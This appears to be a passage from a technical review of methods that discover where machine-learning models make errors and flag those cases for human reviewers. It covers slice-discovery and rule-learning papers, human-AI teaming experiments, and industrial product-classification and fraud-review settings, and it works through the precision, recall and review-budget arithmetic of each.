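In one test, the model has to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. CB-SLICE found a group in which the model had read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. The concepts listed for this group showed that the model had predicted a 2 and ruled out a 3. In another group, the model had read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the model failed on the rare uncoloured ones. The remedy is to add more varied examples of 3 for the first group and more uncoloured pairs of 1s for the second.

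### Why a good explanation can be a poor rule

CB-SLICE can be used only once errors are known, because it groups only images that the model got wrong. Its descriptions may also fit many images that the model got right. For example, "The model reads the right-hand digit as 2" is true of every image in the group of misread 3s, but also of every real 2 that the model reads correctly. A rule based on this description would send all those images to a reviewer.

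The problem is even clearer in a test on bird photographs. The model mislabelled some land birds as waterbirds because it had predicted the concept "medium size". In the data, about 94% of birds with that concept are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% when the background is a lake. This explains the mistake, but it also means a rule flagging medium-sized birds by lakes would select almost only waterbirds, which the model has probably labelled correctly.

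The usual score for these methods, precision@10, is the share of the ten cases best fitting a discovered group that belong to an error group the researchers already know about. Konforti and colleagues report 83% on the bird photographs with jointly trained concept and label predictors, compared with 62% for Domino, an earlier method. But the ten cases all come from the model's errors, so the score doesn't measure how concentrated errors are in a normal stream of images.

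Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, include correct cases in the search. Their method is for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image, and for models that outline objects. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using both its general knowledge and descriptions of a sample of images. A model that handles both images and text then judges whether each object meets the condition. Its internal scores for "yes" and "no" give the match:

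match = exp(yes score) / (exp(yes score) + exp(no score)).

If the condition causes errors, the error rate should rise with the match. GH-ESD takes the objects with a match above 0.5, sorts them, and slides a window along the list, fitting a line relating errors to match within each window. It keeps the condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

Taking the steepest of many lines favours chance patterns, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test, which remained stable when they corrected for multiple testing. Its harmonic mean of precision and recall for the retained conditions was 0.78, against 0.77 for the slopes, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the riskier slope test.

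For the main experiment, experts defined 21 kinds of detection error in a collection of about 12,000 images, most of them from standard public datasets. GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 73%, ten percentage points above the best competing method. Using only conditions from the language model's general knowledge gave 62%, and using only those from image descriptions gave 21%. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the team replaced all predictions outside the defined error groups with the true answers, while a working detector also makes scattered errors that belong to no group.

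GH-ESD finds error groups after the detector has run. Many of the errors are missed objects, which have no box in a new image for the second model to check. The second model could in principle apply a condition about false detections, such as a rubbish container that looks like a truck, to every new "truck" box. Zhang and colleagues instead used the groups to repair models. On bicycles, extra training focused on one error group raised a standard detection score from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training on bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

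Labelling which cases belong to a group takes work too. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this work by having a learner select comments for a person to label. The learner selects the comments whose group membership it predicts with the least confidence. The online comments come from the Jigsaw toxicity collection, and the columns come from the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1.

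For a group defined by the reader reaction "disagree", the best version predicted whether comments belonged to the group with 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 membership labels, 2% of those available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8% of those available. In tests with the simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for groups with telltale words, such as comments about Christians, but results for the "disagree" and "sad" groups barely improved with fewer than 1,000.

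These percentages measure how well the learner recognises the group, not how well it finds the model's errors. They also depend on the size of the group. If 80% of comments were outside it, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. The procedure can be used only once a comment's true label is known, because the function that assigns the comment to a group takes that label as an input.

### Error detection rules with a limit on lost recall

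Error detection and correction rules (EDCR) can flag new cases as likely errors. Xi, Scaria and colleagues introduced the method in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, where the task was to identify how someone was travelling from a GPS trace. EDCR learns a separate detection rule for each label. For example, the rule for "bus" flags a trace if the model predicts "bus" and at least one of several conditions holds.

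One candidate condition is that the speed exceeds a threshold based on the highest speed in the training data. The others come from additional classifiers, one per label, each of which only detects whether a trace has that label. If the main model predicts "bus" but the train classifier's output is positive, the disagreement may indicate an error. These rules are less readable than a slice because only the speed condition describes the journey itself, and a disagreement between two neural networks gives a reviewer little information.

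Xi and colleagues prove how a detection rule changes the precision and recall of a label. The model gives the label to N cases and is right on a share P of them (the label's precision). It finds a share R of all the cases that truly belong to the label (the label's recall). The rule flags a share s of the N cases (the rule's support), and c is the error concentration among the flagged cases. The paper calls c the rule's "confidence", which is unrelated to the model's confidence.

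Flagging removes sN cases from the label, of which (1 − c)sN were right. The precision of the rest is

(P − (1 − c)s) / (1 − s),

an increase of

s / (1 − s) × (c + P − 1).

This is positive exactly when c is greater than 1 − P, the model's error rate on the cases it gives that label. If s is at most 1 − P, the increase is at most cs.

Recall falls because the label loses some correct cases. The number of cases truly belonging to it is PN/R, so recall falls by

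(1 − c)s × R / P.

In an invented example, the model labels 1,000 traces "bus", 800 of them correctly, and there are 1,000 real bus journeys, so precision and recall are both 80%. A rule flags 150 of the traces labelled "bus", 120 of which are errors. Removing those 150 labels raises precision to 770/850, or 90.6%, and lowers recall to 77%.

The user sets ε, the largest acceptable loss of recall. The rule may then flag at most εNP/R correct cases, which is 30 in the example if ε is 3%. The algorithm starts with no conditions. At each step, it adds the condition that most increases the number of flagged errors while keeping the rule within this limit. It stops when no more conditions fit.

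This limit counts only false alarms, so it is not a review budget. In the example, the rule could flag 30 correct traces and all 200 errors, leaving people with 230 traces to review. A team can calculate that maximum in advance, but it can't use ε to set the actual workload precisely unless it knows how many errors the rule will find.

The search can also use up its false-alarm limit on a poor choice of conditions. Suppose condition A finds 50 errors with 30 false alarms, B finds 49 errors with 5 false alarms, C finds 40 errors with 5, and no cases overlap. With a limit of 30 false alarms, the algorithm takes A and stops, although B and C together would find 89 errors with 10 false alarms. Xi and colleagues point out that conditions tend to add fewer new cases as the rule grows, and cite a general guarantee for greedy searches with this property, but the guarantee evidently doesn't rule out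 a result as poor as this one.

The formulas for precision and recall are exact only for the cases the team used to measure s and c, so a finished rule still needs a test on newly labeled cases.

EDCR can also change labels automatically. A correction rule changes one particular label to another when a particular condition holds. The precision of the new label rises only if these changes are right more often than the model's existing predictions of that label. If the model is right on 80% of the traces it labels "bus", a rule that changes other labels to "bus" and is right 75% of the time will lower that precision, even though it corrects many wrong labels.

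### The vehicle-trajectory test

Xi and colleagues tested EDCR on public GPS traces from the GeoLife project, labelled walk, bike, bus, drive or train. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Unlike some earlier studies, they kept segments of the same journey from appearing in both parts. The three neural networks were a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent version (LRCN), and LRCN with an added attention component (LRCNa).

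The table combines the detection results with the networks' accuracy. The flagged share and the remaining error rate are calculated on the assumption that the base error rate is the same in both tests.

| Network | Accuracy before rules | Error concentration | Error coverage | Share flagged | Error rate among unflagged cases | Accuracy after automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 75.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 24% | 0.6% | 75.5% |
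| LRCN | 74.7% | 99.6% | 78.0% | 20% | 6.9% | 76.0% |
| LRCNa | 75.1% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 23% | 1.9% | 76.3% |

These detection results are far better than any slice rule achieved on the public tables. For two of the networks, a business could meet a 3% limit by setting aside about a quarter of the traces. That is still more than twice a 10% budget, because the networks make so many errors.

But the detection results are hard to reconcile with the correction results. On the CNN, the rules found nearly every error with almost no false alarms, yet automatic correction didn't improve accuracy. If the additional classifiers are good enough to expose almost every mistake, they should often help identify the right label too, even though knowing that "bus" is wrong still leaves four other labels to choose from. The test also lacks a comparison with a confidence threshold. It would be unwise to expect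 error concentrations of 99% elsewhere based on this test alone.

In another experiment, Xi and colleagues left out all walking and driving traces when they trained the networks, so the networks were wrong on every such trace in the test. Rules learned from the same incomplete data raised accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%. After the rule learner received 20% of the samples with the missing labels, overall accuracy rose to about 65% for all three networks, which still left about 35% of the final labels wrong. This is useful evidence because new kinds of cases invalidate a certificate based on old data.

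They also varied the limit ε for LRCN. Raising it increased precision and reduced recall, but recall on the test data never fell by more than the limit allowed.

### Checking a language model's mathematics

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) adapts the detection rules to language-model output. A small model, Phi-3, translates a word problem into equations, and ordinary mathematical software solves them. If a rule flags the equations, a larger model is told what triggered the flag and rewrites them. The rules can flag new cases because they don't need the true answer.

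The candidate conditions are ranges of measured properties. Some describe the complexity of the equations, such as how many there are (for example, "four or five equations"), how many multiplications they contain, or how deeply the expressions are nested. Others describe how much Phi-3's answers vary when it answers the same problem ten times. If all ten answers differ, the model is probably uncertain, but if it gives the same wrong answer ten times, these conditions will miss the error.

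The tests used DRAW-1K, with 1,000 algebra problems, and GSM-8K, with 8,500 school problems. Yang and colleagues learned the rules on 10% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. For DRAW-1K, they learned the rules from about 100 problems, on which Phi-3 would make about 25 errors. Training on a larger share of the data gave slightly smaller gains.

The system also flags equations the software can't solve, a check that needs no learning. The table shows how much each part contributes when GPT-4o rewrites the flagged equations. Error concentration and coverage are estimated from the published scores.

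| Dataset | What triggers a flag | Share flagged | Error concentration | Error coverage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAW-1K | Unsolvable equations | 13% | nearly 100% | about 53% | 86.1% |
| DRAW-1K | Learned rules | 28% | about 34% | about 38% | 83.5% |
| DRAW-1K | Either | 36% | about 50% | about 72% | 85.7% |
| DRAW-1K | Every problem | 100% | 25% | 100% | 91.6% |
| GSM-8K | Unsolvable equations | 21% | nearly 100% | about 45% | 69.5% |
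| GSM-8K | Learned rules | 31% | about 85% | about 55% | 70.2% |
| GSM-8K | Either | 43% | about 75% | about 67% | 74.4% |
| GSM-8K | Every problem | 100% | 48% | 100% | 84.4% |

On DRAW-1K, the solvability check alone gave better accuracy than the learned rules, with fewer than half as many flags. Adding the rules to the check nearly tripled the number of flags and slightly reduced accuracy. The rules were much more useful on GSM-8K, where they raised accuracy almost five percentage points above that of the check alone.

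Phi-3's single answers were right on 75.2% of DRAW-1K problems and 52.2% of GSM-8K problems. But the system already generates ten answers per problem, so a majority vote among the solvable ones is a fairer baseline. That vote reached 81.9% and 61.7% without GPT-4o. The full system scored about 4 points higher than the vote on DRAW-1K and 13 points higher on GSM-8K.

In a separate run on DRAW-1K, the larger model, GPT-4o, corrected 75.7% of the wrong answers it received but made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, sending it an answer reduces the expected number of errors only if the answer has more than a 9% chance of being wrong.

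None of these versions comes near a 3% error rate. Even with a perfect human reviewer in place of GPT-4o, the combined rules would leave error rates of about 7% on DRAW-1K and 16% on GSM-8K, and the reviewer would have to read 36% and 43% of the answers, respectively. Phi-3 is now a small, old model, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes on such problems.

A business that plans to send language-model output to people could start with checks like solvability. For a model that extracts data from invoices, a program could test whether the amounts add up to the total. Like the hand-written model assertions described earlier, such a check can be written without examples of past errors. The team can then measure how many more errors a learned rule finds among the answers that pass the check.

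### An error predictor without readable rules

Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, use a second neural network, rather than readable conditions, to predict where an image classifier will be wrong. They run the classifier on held-out images, record whether it is right on each, and train the second network to predict that result from the image. For a new image, this network estimates the probability that the classifier will be right, but gives no explanation. It can flag images before their labels are known and before the classifier has run.

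The tests of MetaErr used three public image collections and deliberately weak classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 64.08% of the images. Setting aside the 10% of predictions that looked least reliable raised accuracy on the rest to 70.19% when the classifier's own confidence was used to choose them, 71.17% with MetaErr, and 72.19% with an average of the two.

These gains are small, and the last figure is impossible. The classifier is right on 64.08% of all the images, so when the test sets aside 10% of them, accuracy on the rest can be at most 64.08/90, or 71.2%. MetaErr would have to detect errors almost perfectly to reach its reported figure, and the combination's figure is above the maximum. When the test sets aside 20% of the images, the maximum is 80.1%, but the combination's reported accuracy is 81.1%. Some results on the other two collections are also above the maximum,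 including results for competing methods.

At least some of the published numbers must therefore be wrong, and the experiment can't show how many errors a team would miss by insisting on readable rules.

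## Experiments with the people who receive the flagged cases

A flag lowers the error rate only if the reviewer does better than the model on the flagged cases. In the toy example from Ackerman and colleagues, the larger rule flags 99 cases, and the model is right on 79% of them and wrong on 21. Suppose reviewers ignore the model's label and decide these cases themselves. If they are right 90% of the time, about 10 errors remain, but if they are right only 70% of the time, about 30 remain, which is more than the model made.

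Most experiments have studied a slightly different setup, in which a person sees the case and the model's label, then accepts or changes the label. The person has to judge when to trust the model, so knowing where it is likely to be wrong should help.

### Learning a model's weak spots by working with it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn on their own where an AI tends to be wrong. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to play a game in which a simulated AI called Marvin labels objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, the player either accepts Marvin's label or presses a "compute" button that gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing, so accepting a label is worthwhile only if its chance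 of being wrong is below 20%. Players can't learn to spot defects themselves, so they can earn money only by working out when Marvin fails.

Marvin's errors followed a condition of the same form as an attention rule, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Players earned more when the condition had one clause than when it had two, and less when the objects had more visible features. In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. She learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

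These conditions were unrealistically clean, because Marvin was always wrong when the condition held and never wrong otherwise. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version in which Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that met the condition and 15% of the rest. The share of players who made the better choice stayed close to 50%. Weak incentives may explain part of this, since accepting a label outside the condition earned only 1 cent on average. But the rule in the toy example is harder to notice than the condition in either version of the game. The model is wrong on 21% of the flagged cases and 3% of the others, so someone who didn't know the rule would see mostly correct labels in both groups.

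Each version of the game had 25 players. Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove careless players, but this also removes people who tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

People who know where a model fails can better decide when to use it, and can sometimes change the situation to prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study of a combat game in which researchers made an AI helper fail under particular conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood such a condition chose better when to use the helper, and could also move their soldiers to lure the enemy out of that corner. A business that can change its model's inputs has a similar option. If a text classifier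 fails on short descriptions, staff can ask the client for a longer one.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues report that updating to a more accurate model can make a person and an AI perform worse together if the new model fails where users had learned to trust the old one. When software applies an attention rule, reviewers don't have to discover the model's weak spots themselves, but the team running the model still has to relearn the rule after each update and tell reviewers what has changed.

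### Warning people about weak groups

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people directly which kinds of cases an AI tends to get wrong. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. In each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's label, and others saw the label plus a warning on cases from two groups where the AI was weak. In the hotel task, these groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The warning described the AI's performance on that group, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

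Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI, so they could control which cases it got wrong. Each participant judged 30 cases, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Warnings appeared on ten cases, including seven of those eight. The warnings therefore flagged a third of all cases, with an error concentration of 70% and an error coverage of 88%. A learned rule would rarely be that good, so the experiment tested warnings under favorable conditions.

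Participants with warnings were significantly more accurate than participants without any AI on hotel reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than participants who saw the AI's labels without warnings. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

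The warnings improved accuracy in only one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. In this group, participants who saw only the AI's label did worse than those who had no AI. Participants could tell the woodpeckers apart, but many who saw only the label deferred to the AI's wrong answer. Adding the warning brought accuracy back up.

On hotel reviews, the warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy in either weak group. There were only two possible answers, so participants who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right on 80% of those cases by always choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People are poor at spotting fake reviews (those without AI were right 56% of the time), so rereading a review would have helped participants little. If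 workers with that accuracy decided the 37 cases flagged by the smaller toy rule themselves, they would make about 16 errors, compared with the model's 13.

Warnings may also change what people do with the other cases. Cabrera and colleagues found that participants tended to rely more on the AI where there was no warning, which was sensible because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. For hotel reviews, the confidence intervals suggest that the AI raised accuracy on these cases, compared with unaided work, by about 20 percentage points with warnings and about 13 without them. Cabrera and colleagues don't report the difference between these two gains as significant.

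### Teaching learned rules in plain language

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes IntegrAI, a method that automatically learns rules for when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it. The researchers taught people these rules before they started work. For each case in the build data, IntegrAI needs the true answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives without help, and whether a person would normally rely on the AI.

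IntegrAI first turns each image or text into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content have similar numbers. It adds the AI's output to the list. A region is then the set of cases close to some centre point, where the distance is

√Σ wⱼ² (xⱼ − cⱼ)².

Here xⱼ is the case's jth number, cⱼ is the centre's, and the weight wⱼ sets how much that number matters. A case is in the region if its distance is below a chosen radius. The search adjusts the centre, weights and radius to find the region where changing people's habits would prevent the most errors. If people now make 30 errors on a region's 100 images and would make 15 by always using the AI's answer, the advice "use the AI" has a gain of 15 there. The method tries both kinds of advice, adds the better region if its gain is large enough, and searches again. Size limits stop a region from being too small to matter or too large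 to describe.

A language model then describes each region, using short captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. The program next searches for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that fit the description well or cases inside that fit it badly. It adds one of each kind to the examples, and the language model writes a new description. For one region of night-time photographs, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not the absence of cars, because captions rarely mention what is missing. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

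An attention rule is based only on the model's errors, while IntegrAI compares them with people's errors. If a model is wrong on 30% of blurry night images and people are wrong on 40%, an attention rule may send those images to people, who would make more errors than the model. IntegrAI would advise them to use the model's answer. But IntegrAI needs a large set of cases that people have already worked on, with and without the AI.

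In the training, a participant attempts an example from a region and learns whether the answer was right. The participant then sees the region's description, the advice, and how well people and the AI do there. At the end, participants repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on Prolific, another site for paid tasks, with about 50 workers in each condition. One task was to decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. The other used exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU collection, and GPT-3.5 supplied answers with one-sentence explanations.

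| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, trained on the learned rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with advice also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen but no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, trained on regions from Domino | 80.4% | not tested |

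Training on the learned rules raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). Trained participants were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8. Training made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little to teach because the AI was much better than the participants, and that its explanations sometimes already included expressions of doubt.

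Practice with feedback, rather than the rules, may explain much of the gain on traffic lights. Participants who trained on regions from Domino, an earlier method for finding groups of errors, saw examples and got feedback but no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points lower, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points. In a separate check with simulated weak spots in the road images, the regions IntegrAI found matched the true ones hardly better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

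Showing advice on screen is closer to what a flag does in a working system, but its effects were inconsistent. Without training, accuracy with advice was 4.2 points higher on traffic lights and 5.2 points lower on exam questions, though neither difference was significant after correction. Advice also added about six seconds per answer on the exam questions.

These experiments don't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the reason for it. The on-screen advice came with the region's description, and Domino training differed from the full training both in its regions and in having no descriptions. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the warnings for hotel reviews gave the AI's accuracy on "this type of instance", while those for pictures were about two classes that the AI confused, which also suggests the alternative answer. Readability is one of the main reasons for preferring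 rules to a confidence threshold, so it is important to know whether readable rules help reviewers more than a bare flag. A direct test would give three groups of reviewers the same flagged cases, mixed with ordinary ones. One group would see no flags, one would see flags alone, and one would see each flag with the condition that triggered it.

### What people make of a discovered slice

A flag with a reason is useful only if people understand the reason. This is hard with images, because many methods return a group of pictures and people must work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning looked at groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, they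 described a type of image on which they thought the model did badly.

Some groups came from Domino, some came from another method, PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors, included for comparison. Johnson and colleagues then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions they checked were correct for 35% of the random groups, 49% of the PlaneSpot groups and 73% of the Domino groups. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

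A description that fitted the pictures well was no more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two methods overall. This is because the methods look for errors. They might show 20 photographs of giraffes behind trees and the model missed the giraffe in most of them, even though it finds most other giraffes behind trees. The same selection effect makes a rule look better on its build data than on new cases.

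Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Members of a reviewer team would disagree in the same way if each had to decide from examples which cases to check. In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, only half the participants accurately described the regions where an AI was weak, and those who did performed significantly better.

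A condition on table columns, such as "age is 60 or more", avoids this step because everyone applies it in the same way. People can still misjudge how much evidence supports it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) applies findings from psychology to rules learned from data. One finding is that people, even psychologists trained in statistics, pay too much attention to a percentage and too little to the number of cases behind it. A rule that is right 90% of the time but covers 1% of the data may seem more convincing than one that is right 80% of the time and covers 10%.

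Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts because people make fewer mistakes with counts than with percentages. For the smaller toy rule, a reviewer would read "13 of 37 past cases were wrong" instead of "35% error rate". The count makes it easier to see how rough the estimate is. With 37 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%, even before accounting for the search that found the rule. Kliegr and colleagues say researchers still need to test this kind of advice on machine-learning rules.

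Johnson and colleagues also describe a classic experiment in which people guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule is just that the numbers go up, but people often miss it because they try only sequences that fit their first guess. A developer who suspects a model fails in snow may likewise look only at snowy images the model got wrong. The researchers suggest tools should show people counterexamples, such as snowy images the model got right.

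People can also help decide what makes a good reason for a flag. In *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021) of IBM Research asked crowd workers to check 2,000 words that strongly influenced a model for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The workers gave over 10,000 judgments within an hour and found 161 words that the model had learned wrongly. For example, it treated the name of the restaurant chain Panera as positive, so it misread a complaint about food poisoning symptoms. Software then flagged tweets where such words contributed heavily to the prediction. The model was wrong on 82 of the 100 tweets with the highest scores, and on 71 of the 100 tweets where it was least confident. But it was wrong on more than half of all test tweets, so both methods could find errors easily. The suspicious word would give a reviewer a clear reason for the flag, but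 Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it helps anyone correct the label.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Accuracy depends on both how many of the AI's errors people correct and how many of its correct labels they change to wrong ones. On traffic lights, the AI alone made 21 errors per 100 images, and trained participants ended with 17.4, or 3.6 fewer. If they never overturned a correct label, they caught 17% of the AI's errors. If they overturned 5% of its correct labels, they caught about 36%. Both figures are far below the 80% catch rate of the invented reviewer in the theory section. With a catch rate of 36% and an overturn rate of 5%, reviewing the 99 flagged cases in the toy example would lower the error rate only from 5% to 4.6%.

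Untrained participants did slightly worse than the AI they were checking. This is consistent with earlier experiments, which Mozannar and colleagues summarise as showing that a person working with an AI usually does no better than whichever of the two performs better alone. But the participants were crowd workers looking at blurred photographs, and they had no information that the AI lacked. A loan officer who can open the full file or phone the applicant may do much better. None of these experiments had a company's own staff review cases flagged by a learned attention rule, so a business can't use them to estimate its catch rate.

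The experiments also involved far more errors than a good model used in business makes. The AI was wrong on 21% of the road images, about 27% of the exam questions, and about 27% of the cases in each of Cabrera and colleagues' three tasks. Psychologists have long observed that in visual searches, such as checking luggage X-rays for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of checking a model's labels, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors when 3% of cases are wrong than when 27% are.

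An attention rule makes errors more common among the cases that reviewers see. In the toy example, the larger rule raises the share of errors from one in 20 to about one in five. This gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, which could raise their catch rate apart from any help they get from the reason for the flag. But about four in five flags are still false alarms, and Cabrera and colleagues point out that people who see alerts constantly start to ignore them. We can't work out the size of either effect in a business from the share of errors alone. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) states that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

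A separate risk is that staff will miss errors in the unflagged cases. Suppose that without the rule, staff glance at all 1,000 labels and correct 40% of the 50 errors. This leaves 30 errors, exactly the 3% limit. With the rule, they study the 99 flagged cases closely and correct 80% of the 21 errors there, or about 17. If they accept every unflagged label, 33 errors remain. The business reviews 90% fewer cases but no longer meets its limit. To do as well as before, staff would have to catch about three of the 29 errors in the unflagged cases. That may be difficult, because only one in 31 of those cases is an error and staff may assume that unflagged labels are correct.

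Poor checking of unflagged cases can also invalidate the tests of whether a rule works. A sample of 1,000 unflagged cases with 20 errors passes the exact binomial test for a 3% limit. If the true error rate is 4%, a sample of that size contains about 40 errors on average, and auditors who overlook half of them will report 20 and pass a rule that should fail. Auditors should therefore decide each label without seeing the model's answer, since participants in the woodpecker test did better without the AI's label. The business can also add cases with known errors to the work of both auditors and reviewers and count how many they find. The share that reviewers find gives their catch rate on the company's own cases, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

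## Reports from working systems

Facebook's engineers used learned rules to repair two models rather than to send flagged cases to reviewers. Cito and colleagues, some of whom worked at the company, ran their rule learner MMD on models that help with software engineering. One of these, Bug2Commit, links a bug to the code change that caused it. According to Eberlein and colleagues, MMD's rules pointed to long crash traces from iOS apps as a major source of errors. A crash trace lists the parts of a program that were running when it failed, so a long one may seem related to many code changes. The engineers gave the model additional features, and it made fewer mistakes.

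The other model recommends which on-call staff should handle a problem. It relied on a legacy feature that added noise to its ranking of candidates. The rules helped engineers identify the conditions where this happened and suppress them.

Both successes are self-reported. The 2025 retelling isn't independent confirmation, because Cito is also one of its authors, and it omits how far the errors fell. The cases are good evidence that a short rule can help engineers find a fault they can fix. But they are not evidence about standing review, because nobody had to keep checking long crash traces by hand.

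Repairing a model can also make its attention rule less useful. In the toy example from Ackerman and colleagues, the larger rule flags 99 of 1,000 cases and catches 21 of the model's 50 errors. Suppose engineers study the flagged cases and fix the cause of 15 of those 21 errors. The model now makes 35 errors, still five too many for a 3% limit. The old rule still flags 99 cases, but only six are errors, so a reviewer must read more than 16 cases to find each error, up from fewer than five. The business needs a new rule learned from the remaining errors.

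Cito and colleagues also suggest using the rules to combine models with different strengths. If a second model makes fewer errors on long traces, software can use its answer whenever the rule applies. This takes no reviewer time, but the second model has to be better on the flagged cases in particular. In the toy example, it would have to be wrong on fewer than 21 of the 99.

### Sorting products at Walmart and Amazon

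*Chimera* (Sun et al., 2014) describes a system Walmart built to sort more than 10 million products into more than 5,000 categories. People continually check its output. Product descriptions are often minimal, and new products arrive all the time.

Chimera combines trained classifiers with rules written by analysts. In an invented example, one rule might put every product with "wedding band" in its title under rings, while another keeps ring binders out of that category. The system can also decline to classify a product. Crowd workers check a sample of each batch, and the business wants at least 92% of the labels to be right. If a batch falls short, analysts study the mistakes, then write new rules or correct the training data, and the system classifies the batch again.

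Of these cases, Chimera comes closest to keeping an error rate within a chosen limit, although the limit is loose. At 92% precision, 8% of the accepted labels are wrong, which would be 800,000 errors in 10 million labelled products. The target also covers only the products that Chimera classifies, so the system can meet it by leaving more products unclassified, whether or not people then sort them.

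Checking a sample costs little at this scale because the number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. With labels for 1,000 randomly chosen products and a true precision of 92%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.7 percentage points of the true value, whether the batch contains 50,000 products or a million. Crowd workers' mistakes are an additional source of error.

Having analysts write rules suited Walmart's team, which had a few developers, a limited budget for crowd work, and analysts who knew the products but had little or no training in computer science. When a new kind of product caused a sudden drop in accuracy, the analysts had to respond first. They could write a rule that took effect at once and changed labels only for the products it matched, whereas retraining a classifier could change labels anywhere in the catalogue. The analysts based their rules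 on errors that crowd workers had found, in effect doing by hand what a rule learner does automatically.

*Proactive and automatic detection of product misclassifications at massive scale*, an Amazon talk, presents a more automatic approach, in which a system looks for misclassified products and corrects them. The system cost less than 10% as much as the original classification. Amazon estimates that a person would have needed thousands of years to find the same mistakes, and another 14.6 years to review and correct them. If that person worked 2,000 hours a year and spent one minute on each product, both invented figures, 14.6 years would cover about 1.75 million products. Amazon's estimates describe the labour saved, but not how many products remain in the wrong category or how many correct labels the system made wrong.

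### Fraud alerts and a fixed number of analysts

A bank that screens payments for fraud has a stricter budget, because its analysts can review only a fixed number of alerts each day. A rule that fits the budget on average will often exceed it. Suppose 1,000 payments arrive each day, the rule flags 9.9% of them on average, and the analysts can review 100. Even if the payments don't change in character, random variation will push the number of flags above 100 on more than two days in five. The bank then has to hold some payments overnight or let some through unchecked.

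The bank needs to prioritize the flagged cases. If its attention rule consists of several slices, it can get a rough order by starting with the slice that had the highest error rate on separate test data. Within a slice, it can order cases by the model's confidence.

The share of errors caught also depends on who reviews each case, even when the rule and the hours worked stay the same. In an invented example, a queue has 50 card payments and 50 bank transfers, with ten errors in each group. Analyst A catches 90% of errors on card payments and 60% on transfers, while analyst B catches 70% on both. Each has time for 50 cases. If A takes the card payments and B takes the transfers, they catch 16 of the 20 errors on average, or 80%. If they swap, they catch 13, or 65%.

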